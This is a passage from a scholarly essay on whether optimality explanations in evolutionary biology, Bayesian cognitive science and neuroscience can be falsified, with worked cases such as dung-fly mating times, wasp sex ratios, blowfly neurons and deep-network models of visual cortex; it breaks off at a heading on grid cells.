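The spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that support the dome of St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, and the figures fit the space beautifully. Gould and Lewontin argued that a dome on rounded arches has to have such spaces, and that the artists made good use of them. They warned that biologists who explain a structure by its present use may be making the same mistake as a visitor who supposes that the builders made the spaces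 for the mosaics.

Bialek replies that nobody has supported the visitor's theory with a calculation, and that it is hard to imagine one. Spaces of many shapes could have displayed the mosaics well, but only a few could have helped to hold up the dome. He therefore regards the spandrels as a good, perhaps optimal, solution to the problem of supporting the dome. In his view, anyone who proposes that an organism maximizes a quantity must show that high values are hard to achieve. If random arrangements do almost as well, as with the cells of the human retina, the proposal predicts little.

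This is a useful test of an objective, and it rules out many casual stories. A high score on a hard problem is also unlikely to be an accident. But Bialek gives no calculation for the dome either. His reply also does not answer Gould and Lewontin's main point, because someone who started from the mosaics would still misunderstand why the spaces were there. He calls their argument a caution rather than an objection.

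### What a failed model refutes

John Maynard Smith, one of the founders of optimality modeling in biology, had answered an earlier version of the charge in 1978. He pointed out that a biologist who builds such a model must state what the animal could have done, what selection favors and how offspring inherit the trait. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The biologist takes for granted the general proposition that nature optimizes and does not test it. Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker defended the same position in 1990, arguing that optimality models help biologists understand particular adaptations and the constraints on them, and are not meant to demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions.

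Under this reply, individual models are falsifiable. A model that predicts a mating time of 41 minutes can be wrong, and if it is, the biologist knows that something in it needs to change. But the general proposition that animals are optimal is not falsifiable, because biologists keep it whatever the result. Also, if a study assumes that an animal is optimal in order to discover its constraints, a good fit can't serve as independent evidence that the animal is optimal.

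Other sciences also protect some of their assumptions, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that good research programs have to. A protected assumption still needs support. According to *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001), Maynard Smith accepted this. He denied that his methods required nature to optimize, but agreed that they would be useless unless organisms were well adapted for survival and reproduction. He also worried that the search for functions could degenerate into a contest of ingenuity.

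A sharper exchange followed in 1987 over optimal foraging theory, which assumes that animals feed as efficiently as possible and uses this to predict what they will eat and how long they will stay in one place. Graham Pierce and John Ollason gave eight reasons for calling the theory a complete waste of time. They argued that biologists had no good reason to expect natural selection to make foraging optimal, and no way to test whether it had. Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same journal that biologists should not throw away the insights gained from such models. A model can describe what an animal ought to do under stated conditions even if real animals fall short. This defense works if biologists report when animals fall short of the model, but Pierce and Ollason are right if biologists always change the model until it fits.

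### Forty-one minutes on a cow pat

Defenders of optimality models often cite Parker's work on the yellow dung fly. Males wait around fresh cow droppings, where females come to lay their eggs. The last male to mate with a female before she lays fertilizes most of her eggs, and his share rises with mating time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A male that stays too long loses time he could have spent finding another female.

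To measure the gain from staying, Parker mated females with two males, one of which he had sterilized with radiation. He interrupted the second mating after various times and used the proportion of eggs that hatched to work out how many each male had fertilized. In the field, he found that a male spent about 156 minutes, on average, guarding a female while she laid her eggs and then searching for the next one. If g(t) is the share of eggs gained from a mating of t minutes, the male's rate of gain is

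g(t) / (156 + t)

The rate is highest when one more minute of mating would add as much as the male gains in an average minute over the whole cycle. Parker calculated that this happens at 41 minutes, and the matings he observed lasted about 36.

Neither the fertilization curve nor the 156 minutes came from fitting the length of matings, so the predicted length could have been badly wrong. The objective is less independent of the observed length, because Parker had watched the flies for years and knew roughly how long they mated when he proposed it. The five-minute gap also matters less than it seems to. If the male's share rises as 1 − e^(−ct), with c chosen so that 41 minutes is best, a male that stops at 36 minutes achieves 99.5 percent of the highest possible rate, and one that continues for an hour achieves 96 percent. Selection against a five-minute error would therefore be weak.

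Parker and his colleagues later amended the model to allow for the effect of other males' behavior on the best mating time, which hardly changed the predicted time. They also allowed for males of different sizes. Large males displace a rival's sperm faster, so they should finish mating sooner, as they do.

Another amendment was less successful. A male gains his share much faster with a virgin, since there is no rival's sperm to displace. If males can recognize virgins, they should mate with them for about 11 minutes and with other females for about 42. They mated for equally long with both. Parker and his colleagues suggested that males can't tell the difference, or that the length of matings with virgins doesn't serve the male's interests. Only about 3 percent of the females arriving at the droppings were virgins, so a male that couldn't recognize them should spend 41.5 minutes with every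 female. The first suggestion is the kind of repair that Gould and Lewontin complained about, because it keeps the objective and changes an assumption about what the fly can perceive. But an experimenter could test whether males recognize virgins by looking for any other difference in how they treat them.

### Bacteria that caught up with a calculation

Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson tested a similar excuse directly in 2002. They used a computer model of the metabolism of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which they and other researchers had reconstructed largely from its genome. The model contains the chemical reactions the cell can carry out and requires the cell to make each internal compound as fast as it uses it. Given how fast the cell takes up food and oxygen, the computer finds the combination of reactions that produces new cell material fastest.

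The calculated growth rates matched experiments on several foods, but bacteria fed only glycerol grew much more slowly than the model predicted. A defender of the model could say that the bacteria had not yet adapted to glycerol. Ibarra and his colleagues therefore grew them on it for 40 days, or about 700 generations. They kept moving some of the bacteria to fresh food before the old food ran out, so that the fastest growers took over. The growth rate more than doubled and settled at the predicted optimum, and it did so again when they repeated the experiment.

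Here the objective, the list of reactions and the method of calculation were all fixed before the bacteria evolved. The prediction would have failed if the bacteria had stopped improving well below the optimum, or exceeded it in a way the model ruled out. But the model needed measurements of how fast the cells took up glycerol and oxygen, and it did not predict how far evolution would raise those rates. The experimenters also made survival depend on fast growth. Their result therefore shows that selection for growth can bring a whole metabolism to a calculated optimum, but not that growth rate is what selection has favored in the bacterium's natural habitat.

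### How many sons a wasp should have

In many small parasitic wasps, brothers compete with one another to mate with the females that hatch beside them. A mother that lays alone needs only enough sons to fertilize her daughters, and any further sons are wasted. William Hamilton worked out in 1967 what should happen when several females lay in the same place. Suppose that n females lay equal numbers of eggs, and that all mating takes place there before the daughters leave. If one female makes a fraction x of her offspring male and the others make a fraction y of theirs male, her success is proportional to

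(1 − x) + x/(x + (n − 1)y) × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the matings that her sons win, which is their share of all the males times the number of females. No female can gain by changing her own fraction when all of them use

(n − 1)/(2n)

This makes the share of sons a quarter for two females, two-fifths for five, and nearly half for a large group. The genetics of wasps lowers these figures slightly.

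The wasps do not jointly maximize anything here, and evolution does not increase any single score. If two females each produced fewer than one son for every four offspring, both would leave more descendants, but either could then gain by producing more sons. In general, selection simply maximizes a standard measure of population growth only if environmental changes never alter the ranking of the competing types (Metz, 2008). The other females are part of a wasp's environment, and what they do alters which sex ratio is best.

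In 1980, John Werren extended Hamilton's reasoning to the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, whose females sometimes lay eggs in a fly pupa that another female has already used. The best proportion of sons for the second female depends on how many eggs she adds. If about 9 percent of the first brood are male, a second brood of equal size should be 21 percent male, and one a quarter of the size should be 59 percent male. If she adds fewer than about a seventh as many eggs as the first female, they should all be sons, because her few sons can mate with the first female's many daughters. Werren used wasps with different eye colors to tell the broods apart, and found that the proportion of sons fell steeply as the second brood grew, as predicted.

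Hamilton's theory was 13 years old by then, and Werren did not fit any parameters to the second female's choice. He measured the first brood's sex ratio and the second brood's relative size in the wasps. But biologists disagreed about how well the prediction fit the data. Orzack and Sober (1994) collected their verdicts in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*. One textbook reported "incredible precision". Another pointed out the close fit beside a graph that omitted some of the worst-fitting data. A third author saw "a great deal of scatter". None of them had stated beforehand how large a discrepancy would count as failure.

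Even a statistical test may not settle such a dispute. Hamilton's formula predicts zero sons for a female that lays alone, although real females almost always have some. A common test of fit divides by the expected number, so a prediction of zero makes the misfit infinite. The same model could still pass a test of whether predicted and observed sex ratios rise together.

### A vote on adaptationism

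Orzack and Sober wanted to test adaptationism itself. They defined it as the claim that, for most traits above the level of molecules, selection is enough to explain the trait and the trait is the best of the locally available alternatives. They distinguished this from the weaker claim that selection was an important cause of a trait. Because adaptationism is a claim about most traits, a long run of traits that don't fit it can refute it, though a single one can't.

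For each trait, they proposed comparing the data with a model that includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation and other evolutionary forces. The trait counts as optimal if the model's predictions match the data within statistical error and individuals don't differ significantly in how well they fit the model. The second condition is necessary because a population's average can match the model even when individuals don't. If a model predicts that each wasp should dig a nest 60 percent of the time and take over another's nest 40 percent of the time, a population might match it even if 60 percent of the wasps always dug and the rest never did.

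Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that met their requirements. In one, on digger wasps, females in New Hampshire dug their own nests and entered other females' nests in the predicted proportions, and individuals did not differ significantly in their mix. The same model failed in Michigan. The other set covered 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from a single female. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none fitted the predicted values well, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important but had not made the wasps optimal. They suggested that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle whether adaptationism is true in general, and said they would accept it if, for example, 45 out of 50 traits proved optimal.

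Orzack and Sober's proposal also limits how biologists can repair a failed model. They may add a new constraint only on independent grounds, and the revised model must remove the differences between individuals. Orzack and Sober added that stories about drift and by-products are as easy to invent as adaptive ones, so if being easy to invent stories for made adaptationism untestable, the view that many forces matter would be untestable too.

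*Testing Adaptationism* (Brandon and Rausher, 2017), a comment first published in 1996, called both the definition and the test seriously flawed. As Godfrey-Smith explains, they argued that the test was biased because a model with selection alone could win even if a model with only some other force would have fitted equally well. Godfrey-Smith thinks they found a real gap, and suggests comparing models of similar complexity, some of which describe selection in detail and others drift or development. He also suggests checking whether an animal resembles distant relatives with the same way of life more than close relatives with a different one, which would show that selection has overcome evolutionary history.

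In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick raises a problem that better statistics would not solve. Suppose drift carries a small group of animals through a stage that leaves them worse off, and selection then takes them to a better design, which spreads through the species. A model with selection alone predicts the final design correctly, although the species would never have reached it without drift. Selection would get the credit under Orzack and Sober's test, which depends only on whether the model predicts the outcome. The model also can't explain why some designs never arose, because it includes only those that were available.

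### Using the models without the doctrine

Godfrey-Smith thinks part of the quarrel comes from confusing three views. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and constraints so few, that biologists can predict most outcomes of evolution from selection alone. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to look for good design when studying an organism. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology, and that selection solves it. None of these views implies another. Richard Dawkins, for example, can accept that most genetic change is due to drift and still think that selection solves biology's central problem.

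The charge of unfalsifiability applies differently to each of the three kinds of adaptationism. Data can count against empirical adaptationism, although Orzack and Sober's critics show how hard it is to design a fair test. Methodological adaptationism is advice, which is neither true nor false, so it should be judged by whether it leads to discoveries more often than other advice. Explanatory adaptationism is partly a judgment about which questions are important, and Godfrey-Smith doubts that biological data could settle it. Novick objects that the three views are less independent in practice, because biologists who defend the empirical and methodological views rely on the explanatory view that adaptation is the central problem.

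The philosopher Angela Potochnik argued in 2009 that the success of optimality models does not depend on whether adaptationism is true. Biologists can use a model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait, which she called the strong use. She thought they more often make a weaker claim, that the model correctly represents what selection contributed. A model used in this weak way can be right about the direction of selection even if drift or inheritance kept the animal from reaching the optimum.

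The weak use avoids much of what Gould and Lewontin attacked, but it is also harder to refute. A biologist can explain away any gap between the model and the animal by saying that other forces interfered, unless the size of the interference is measured separately or the direction of the effect is predicted beforehand. Hamilton's model does predict a direction, since a female should have a higher proportion of sons when more females lay eggs beside her. A few of the *Nasonia* strains did not follow even the predicted trends.

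## Free choice of priors, costs and losses in theories of the brain

The critic's second premise is that investigators choose the objective, or repair it, after they have seen the behavior. Psychologists have argued about this mostly in connection with Bayesian models, which treat perceiving, reasoning and deciding as inference from uncertain evidence and work out the best possible solution. A modeler can adjust the prior, the likelihood (how probable the evidence would be in each possible state of the world) and the utility function, which scores the outcomes. Changing the prior can often produce the same predictions as changing the utilities, as with the observer of the faint light.

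Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that modelers use their freedom to choose priors, costs and losses to make almost any behavior look optimal. They wrote that if the data had come out differently, a different Bayesian theory would have supported the same conclusion.

### Slow gratings, rare cards and restless goalkeepers

One of their cases is an illusion of speed. Moving patterns often look slower when their contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson proposed that the brain expects things to move slowly and leans on this expectation when the evidence is poor. Suppose that the prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, and that the eye measures a speed of 10. The best estimate is then

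estimate = measurement × (prior variance)/(prior variance + noise variance)

If the noise at high contrast has a standard deviation of 5, the estimate is 10 × 100/125 = 8. If the noise at low contrast has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate falls to 5.

Weiss and his colleagues acknowledged having no direct evidence for the slow prior. They also added a function that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast, and Bowers and Davis say its only justification was that it improved the fit. Later experiments found that fast patterns often look faster at low contrast. A bell-curve prior centered on zero speed can't produce this effect because it lowers every speed estimate. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli wrote that their version of the model could accommodate such a result with "a prior that increases at high speeds."

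So the slow prior was falsifiable, and evidence counted against it, but the claim that motion perception is optimal survived because a new prior was available. The new prior can also be tested, by measuring how often images cross the retina at each speed. Until someone does that, the main reason to believe it is the result it was introduced to explain.

In a second case, from research on reasoning, participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other." Logically they should turn the A and the 7, since only an A paired with something other than a 2 breaks the rule. Most people pick the A, many also pick the 2, and few pick the 7. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people choose the cards that tell them most about whether As and 2s go together. When As and 2s are both rare, the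 2 will often have an A behind it if the rule holds, but hardly ever if letters and numbers are unrelated, so it is worth turning. The 7 will almost never have an A behind it in either case, so turning it tells them little.

This explanation depends on the assumption that As and 2s are rare, although they are not rare among the four cards on the table. An analysis of 65 experiments on a related task, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from an "if … then" statement, needed the opposite assumption to fit the data. Oaksford and Chater answered that people take the statement as a conjecture when they are asked to test it and as an assertion when they are asked to reason from it, and that only a conjecture suggests rarity. Bowers and Davis object that this assumption came from the behavioral data and not from Bayesian principles. They are right about that, but the assumption also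 implies that people's choices should differ if an experimenter presents the same statement as a conjecture to some and as an assertion to others.

Theorists can change the utility function too. Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick do best by waiting to see where the ball goes, yet they usually jump before they know. Michael Bar-Eli and his colleagues suggested that goalkeepers optimize something other than saves, because they feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but point out that if goalkeepers had waited, they would also have counted as optimal, with saves as the utility. Testing the suggestion would require measuring separately how much goalkeepers mind standing still, and showing that those who mind most jump most often.

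### Models and frameworks

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the charge confuses a model with a framework. Data can refute a model, which makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, but cannot directly refute a framework, which is a set of tools for making models. They judge a framework by whether it keeps producing new predictions that experiments confirm or keeps needing ad hoc patches. By this standard, they wrote, the Bayesian framework does no worse than the germ theory of disease or the theory of evolution by natural selection.

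They also argued that optimal solutions are a tool for explaining behavior by its function, and that the aim is usually not to show that people are optimal. Once a modeler assumes optimality, the problem fully determines the solution, so the model is only a claim about what problem people are solving and what they assume about the world. This resembles Maynard Smith's defense of optimality models in biology and has the same drawback. Because the model assumes optimality, a good fit can't count as evidence that people are optimal.

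In reply to the criticism about flexibility, Griffiths and colleagues argued that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, but that these are less visible. For example, people recognize common words faster than rare ones, and their speed depends roughly on the logarithm of a word's frequency. Builders of neural network models put this logarithm in by hand because it fits the data. The Bayesian reader, a model by Dennis Norris, who coauthored the reply, gives a reason for the relationship by treating a word's frequency as its prior probability.

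Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, used the same model to make the opposite point. Norris had said that a word's prior could also reflect influences such as the age at which people learn it, and he had changed how the model decides whether a string of letters is a word. Only the claim that reading is nearly optimal stayed the same across versions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that optimality is only a tool. Bowers and Davis added that another set of priors and likelihoods would quite probably fit as well as the published set.

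The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Bowers and Davis said they had never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others, and they accepted productivity as the test of the framework. But they thought Bayesian modelers rarely compared their models with serious rivals. Griffiths and colleagues responded with a list of several papers that had done so, including one that tested seven non-Bayesian alternatives. Settling how often researchers make such comparisons would take a count of the literature rather than examples chosen by either side.

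### Where the prior comes from

A year earlier, Jones and Love (2011) argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that most Bayesian models make assumptions about the environment that nobody has measured, and that researchers seldom compare several Bayesian models of the same task. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that Bayesian researchers do compare models and pay close attention to the structure of the environment.

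A modeler can measure the environment, take the prior from those measurements and predict behavior, or can start with the behavior and find whatever prior would make it optimal. The second method is a sensible way to find out what someone believes, but only if the person reasons well, which the modeler has to assume.

In 2006, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students to predict eight quantities from partial information, such as how long a man would live if he was already 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They took the prior from real data, in this case on how long people live, so they could not adjust it to fit the answers. The students' predictions were often close to the best possible ones. But Michael Mozer and his colleagues showed that a simple rule, in which each student remembers just two cases, fitted the answers equally well, though the Bayesian model did better than that rule in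 later experiments by Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish. Bowers and Davis suggested another explanation, that students simply know that life expectancy is about 75 and add a few years for someone who is already older.

Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, gives more examples in which there is nothing to adjust. In one, participants judge where a body is likely to lie from the reports of unreliable witnesses, and the task itself fixes the prior probabilities. She also separates flexibility from vagueness. A vague theory makes no definite prediction, whereas a flexible one makes a definite prediction for each setting of its parameters. John Anderson's model of how people sort objects into groups is flexible in this sense. After n objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new group is

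(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn)

where c is a free parameter. With ten objects already sorted, this is 19 percent if c is 0.3 and 2 percent if c is 0.8. Researchers could nevertheless compare the model with its rivals across values of c, and some of the rivals predicted people's groupings better. As Hahn notes, nobody concluded that the participants were irrational. The model had failed as a description of what people do when they sort things.

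In *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2017), Sean Tauber, Daniel Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers proposed that many modelers should drop the claim of optimality. They distinguished models that serve as a standard of good reasoning from models that only describe what people believe and how they use those beliefs. In a descriptive model, the prior is a psychological hypothesis that a researcher may fit to data. For the question about life spans, a researcher would estimate what the students believe about length of life instead of looking up the actual figures. The model could then describe the students' reasoning correctly even if their beliefs were wrong.

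A descriptive model avoids the conflict between fitting a prior and claiming that people are optimal, and it can still fail. A prior fitted to one set of answers may predict another set badly, or a model without Bayes' rule may do better with fewer parameters. But a descriptive model no longer explains why people reason as they do by appeal to optimality, so the criticism of optimality explanations does not apply to it. In *The Myth of the Bayesian Brain* (2025), Madhur Mangalam again objected that Bayesian accounts of the brain are too flexible to be tested properly.

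### Three codes and three losses

The objective that a neural system optimizes is often uncertain. Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons are organized to transmit information efficiently. Many neuroscientists have since assumed that the right objective is to maximize Shannon information, the average reduction in uncertainty about a stimulus. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) see no general reason to prefer this objective.

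Their simplest example concerns two neurons that report on a stimulus with two features. Before the neurons respond, the standard deviation of each feature is 10. Three possible codes reduce these uncertainties to different degrees:

| Uncertainties that remain | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | 9 | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

The first code transmits the most information, which here depends only on the product, even though it encodes nothing about the second feature. The second code has the lowest sum, so it is best for an animal whose losses grow in proportion to its errors. The third has the lowest sum of squares and suits an animal for which large errors are especially harmful. Park and Pillow conclude that which code is optimal depends on the loss function.

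Information can be a poor guide to performance even when only one answer matters. Suppose two students take an exam on which each question has four equally likely answers. One can always rule out two answers but guesses between the other two. The second picks the right answer 80 percent of the time, and when she is wrong she has no idea which of the other three is correct. The first student has slightly more information per question, 1 bit compared with 0.96, but will score 50 percent on average while the second scores 80.

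Still, a theorist can't make every code optimal by choosing among reasonable losses. A code that left uncertainties of 6 and 6 would be worse than the third code for both features, so no loss that grows with uncertainty could favor it. A code that left 4.5 and 6.5 would be better than the third code for the first feature. But it would be worse if the loss were the product of the two uncertainties, which is 29.25, or the sum of the two uncertainties raised to any one positive power. To make it the best of the four, the theorist would need something like a loss that treats as a failure any uncertainty above 4.5 in the first feature or above 6.5 in the second, which is close to a trivial objective.

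### The blowfly's response to contrast

Park and Pillow then turned to a 1981 study in which Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts that occur in natural scenes and recorded how large monopolar cells in the blowfly's visual system respond to sudden changes in contrast. If such a cell has a limited number of response levels and no noise, it transmits the most information by using all its levels equally often. Its response to a given contrast should then be proportional to the share of natural contrasts that are lower. The recorded responses matched this prediction very closely, and many neuroscientists regard the study as the first experimental confirmation of Barlow's theory.

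The prediction changes if the fly minimizes its errors instead. Suppose that it reconstructs the contrast from the cell's response, and that an error of size e costs eᵖ. Let f(x) be how common contrast x is, and let g′(x) be the slope of the response curve there. Each response level then covers a range of contrasts about 1/g′(x) wide, so the errors at x are roughly that large. The average cost is lowest, for a fixed total range of responses, when

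g′(x) is proportional to f(x)^(1/(1 + p))

As p approaches zero, the slope becomes proportional to f(x), which gives Laughlin's curve. When one contrast is eight times as common as another, the curve should be eight times as steep at the more common one if the cell maximizes information, four times as steep if p is 1/2, and twice as steep if p is 2. A higher p gives more of the response range to rare contrasts, where errors would otherwise be large.

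Park and Pillow read ten response values and the distribution of natural contrasts off Laughlin's published figure, and fitted a smooth curve to the distribution. They then calculated the best response for p = 1/2, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4. The root mean square difference between the measured and predicted responses was 0.051 for maximizing information and 0.015 for p = 1/2, on a scale where the whole response range is 1. These two predicted curves look similar, but they differ more clearly in how often the cell should use each response level. A cell that maximizes information uses all levels equally often, whereas the measured curve implies that the fly's cell uses the middle levels more. With p at 1 or 2, the predicted use of the middle levels is too high.

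The fit could not get worse, because maximizing information is one member of the family from which they chose the best. But the size of the improvement was not guaranteed, and one adjustable exponent can't fit every possible set of ten points. The exact exponent is less certain. It was the smallest positive value they tried, and the next was 1, so the data suggest a value between 0 and 1.

The result also depends on measuring errors in units of contrast, as Park and Pillow acknowledge. The information curve doesn't, because stretching the scale preserves the order of the contrasts. But a theorist could get the p = 1/2 curve from squared error by stretching each part of the contrast scale in proportion to the square root of f(x). The square root of the error on one scale and the square of the error on another therefore fit the data equally well.

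Jonathan Schaffner and his colleagues provided some independent support for p = 1/2 in 2023. They considered an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options drawn from its natural environment, with a reward proportional to the stimulus, and found that the code that earns the most reward is the same as the code for p = 1/2. They derived this result without fitting Laughlin's cells, but it remains an open question whether those cells serve choices of this kind.

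A very different exponent fitted best for a second blowfly neuron, H1, which responds to motion. Park and Pillow obtained p = 5.75 when they assumed that the fly's prior matched the bell-shaped distribution of the laboratory stimuli, but the predicted firing rate was still too high for fast motion in one direction. The match improved, with p = 8.5, when they tried a prior in which extreme motions are more common, as they are for blowflies in free flight. They present these exponents as descriptions of one recording, not as estimates of what the neuron is for. They also say that their theory has many degrees of freedom, and that different combinations of loss and constraint may fit the same neuron.

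The blowfly example shows that objectives can be rejected. Given the contrasts that Laughlin measured and a cell without noise, maximizing information predicts the wrong response curve, and so does minimizing squared error in contrast. But it is easy to find a replacement when there is a whole family of losses to choose from. Testing the replacement would require keeping the exponent p at 1/2 and predicting the response curve of a fly from a habitat with a different distribution of contrasts. The better fit adds little support to the general claim that neurons are optimal for some loss, because that claim would have been compatible with whichever exponent fit best.

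### Optimality restored by a trade-off

A theorist can also save an objective by adding a second one. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes this pattern in several theories of the brain. One theory held that brain connections are laid out to use as little wiring as possible. Researchers then found that brains use more wiring than necessary, and defenders now say that brains strike the best balance between saving wiring and communicating efficiently. Another theory held that brain activity sits exactly at the border between order and disorder, because this is best for transmitting and storing information. When measurements showed that it often doesn't, theorists proposed that the optimum balances the benefits of that border against those of stability or flexibility.

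Trade-offs are real, and a proposed trade-off between wiring and communication can be wrong. If another layout had both less wiring and better communication than the real brain, the real brain would not be optimal under any positive weights on the two. As with the adjustable weight in the lens formula, the repair is empty only when the theorist chooses new weights for each brain.

Rubinov thinks that such stories survive partly because "the brain is not optimal" offers no alternative explanation. He therefore asks for rival models built from what is already known. For example, brains may have long connections because particular sensory and motor functions need them, without optimizing communication overall. He shows why the choice of rival matters with an artificial network whose central regions seem unusually easy to control. They score 3.02 on his measure, compared with about 2.72 in random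 networks that share only each region's number of connections, so the feature looks significant. But random networks that also share the clusters already known to exist score about 3.00, so the feature needs no further explanation. He estimates that more than three thousand studies over a decade tested a new feature only against a rival that left out relevant known facts.

### The free energy principle

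The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the limiting case, because its main defender agrees that it can't be falsified. It holds, roughly, that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or an animal, behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here p(o) is the probability of the creature's sensations o under its internal model, so −ln p(o) measures how surprising they are. D is never negative, and measures how far the creature's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from those given by Bayes' rule. A creature can reduce F by improving its beliefs or by acting in ways that make its sensations less surprising.

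One objection is that a creature that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Rubinov uses this example, noting that animals could predict their sensations very well in such places but tend not to seek them out, and that theorists respond by adding motivation to the objective. Friston and his colleagues answer that surprise depends on what the creature expects. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. The surprise is then 0.11 for being fed and 2.3 for being hungry, so the animal should leave the room and look for food.

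The answer is consistent, but it depends entirely on the prior. If the two probabilities are exchanged, the theory predicts that the animal will stay in the dark and starve. As in the work that replaced costs with prior beliefs, what an animal wants becomes what it expects, and the principle alone doesn't determine what it expects. Natural selection removes animals that expect to starve, which is a good reason to favor the first prior, but that reason comes from evolutionary biology rather than the principle.

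In a 2018 interview, Friston compared the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action in physics, which can't be falsified either. He distinguished the free energy principle from hypotheses about how brains carry it out. One of these is predictive coding, according to which some neurons send predictions to earlier stages of processing and others send back the errors. Experiments can count against predictive coding. The comparison with physics is partly fair. The principle of stationary action doesn't predict the path of a ball until a physicist supplies formulas for the ball's energy, and those formulas can be wrong. But if the failure of a hypothesis such as predictive coding isn't evidence against the free energy principle, then the hypothesis's success doesn't support the principle either.

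The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the mathematics of the free energy principle is a modeling tool and has no empirical content until someone interprets its terms. Other critics have questioned whether the principle applies to living things. Miguel Aguilera and his colleagues examined simple linear systems in 2022 and found that the conditions required by the theory held for only a narrow range of them and excluded the asymmetric interaction with the environment that is typical of animals. Experiments can test whether a brain satisfies the assumptions of a theorem, even though they cannot refute the theorem itself.

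Takuya Isomura, Friston and their colleagues reported an experimental validation of the free-energy principle in 2023. They stimulated rat neurons in a dish with mixtures of two hidden signals, and the neurons gradually came to respond selectively to one signal or the other. A model that minimizes free energy, fitted to the early responses, predicted how the connections would change afterward. That prediction could have failed, so its success is evidence for the model. But Isomura and Friston had already argued that networks of this type minimize free energy whenever they minimize a certain ordinary cost function, so the same prediction could have been made from that cost function without the concept of free energy.

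## Artificial networks trained on an objective as evidence about the brain

Many neuroscientists now train an artificial network to do something that animals can do, such as recognizing objects, and compare its units with the neurons in some part of the brain. If the units and neurons respond alike, the researchers conclude that this part of the brain is optimized for the same task. Richards and his colleagues rely partly on such comparisons when they propose explaining brains by objectives, learning rules and architectures.

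*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes the model case, a 2014 study in which Daniel Yamins and his colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks to sort pictures into categories. Such networks search for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The researchers then used weighted sums of the activity of each network's units to try to predict how neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys responded to the same pictures. IT cortex is a late stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in later work on hundreds of networks, those that recognize objects better generally also predict IT cortex better.

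Investigators used the neurons' responses only to set the weights of the sums, not to train these networks. This seems to protect the method from the charge that investigators choose the objective after seeing the data. But to infer the brain's objective from its resemblance to these networks, they must also assume that networks trained on other tasks would have resembled the brain less.

### Hard tasks and few solutions

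The best defense of the inference is in Cao and Yamins's *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). They call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. A harder task therefore can't have more solutions than an easier one, and usually has fewer. Countless networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 kinds of object. If a brain and a network can both do the second task, they probably do it in similar ways. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle.

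They add that the success of these networks would otherwise be a kind of miracle, because there are vastly more ways to get the responses of IT neurons wrong than right, and a network trained only on labeled pictures is unlikely to predict them by luck. This argument fails if the responses are easy to predict, so they cite controls. Untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that correspond to other brain areas and even real neurons from other areas all predicted the responses significantly less well than the matching layer of the trained network.

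Cao and Yamins offer the principle as a heuristic that doesn't always work. For it to work, the network's task has to be close to one that mattered in the animal's evolution, and its architecture has to be roughly comparable to the brain's. The network should also be only just large enough for the task, because a larger one could solve it in more ways. Finally, the brain area must owe its form to the demands of the task. If ancestry or limits on development shaped the area instead, there is no reason to expect a network trained on the task to resemble it. Cao and Yamins describe their approach as a kind of methodological adaptationism.

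Even when all this holds, the contravariance principle limits only how many solutions a task has. Inferring the objective from the solution requires that few other tasks share it. If naming objects, telling individual photographs apart and matching pictures to captions all require much the same features, a network trained on any of them will resemble IT cortex. So the better the principle works, the harder it may be to tell one demanding objective from another. Cao and Yamins's list of controls doesn't include a network trained equally well on a different visual task.

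The evidence also varies between brain areas. V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, has many neurons that respond to edges. Cao and Yamins report that deep networks predict these neurons' responses substantially better than a standard formula for edge-detecting filters does. But *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that handcrafted filters substantially outperformed trained networks on its V1 data. Training a network on labeled images improved its predictions only modestly over those of a network with random connection strengths. If a random network does nearly as well as a trained one, the trained network's fit is weak evidence about what V1 is optimized for.

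### Grid cells

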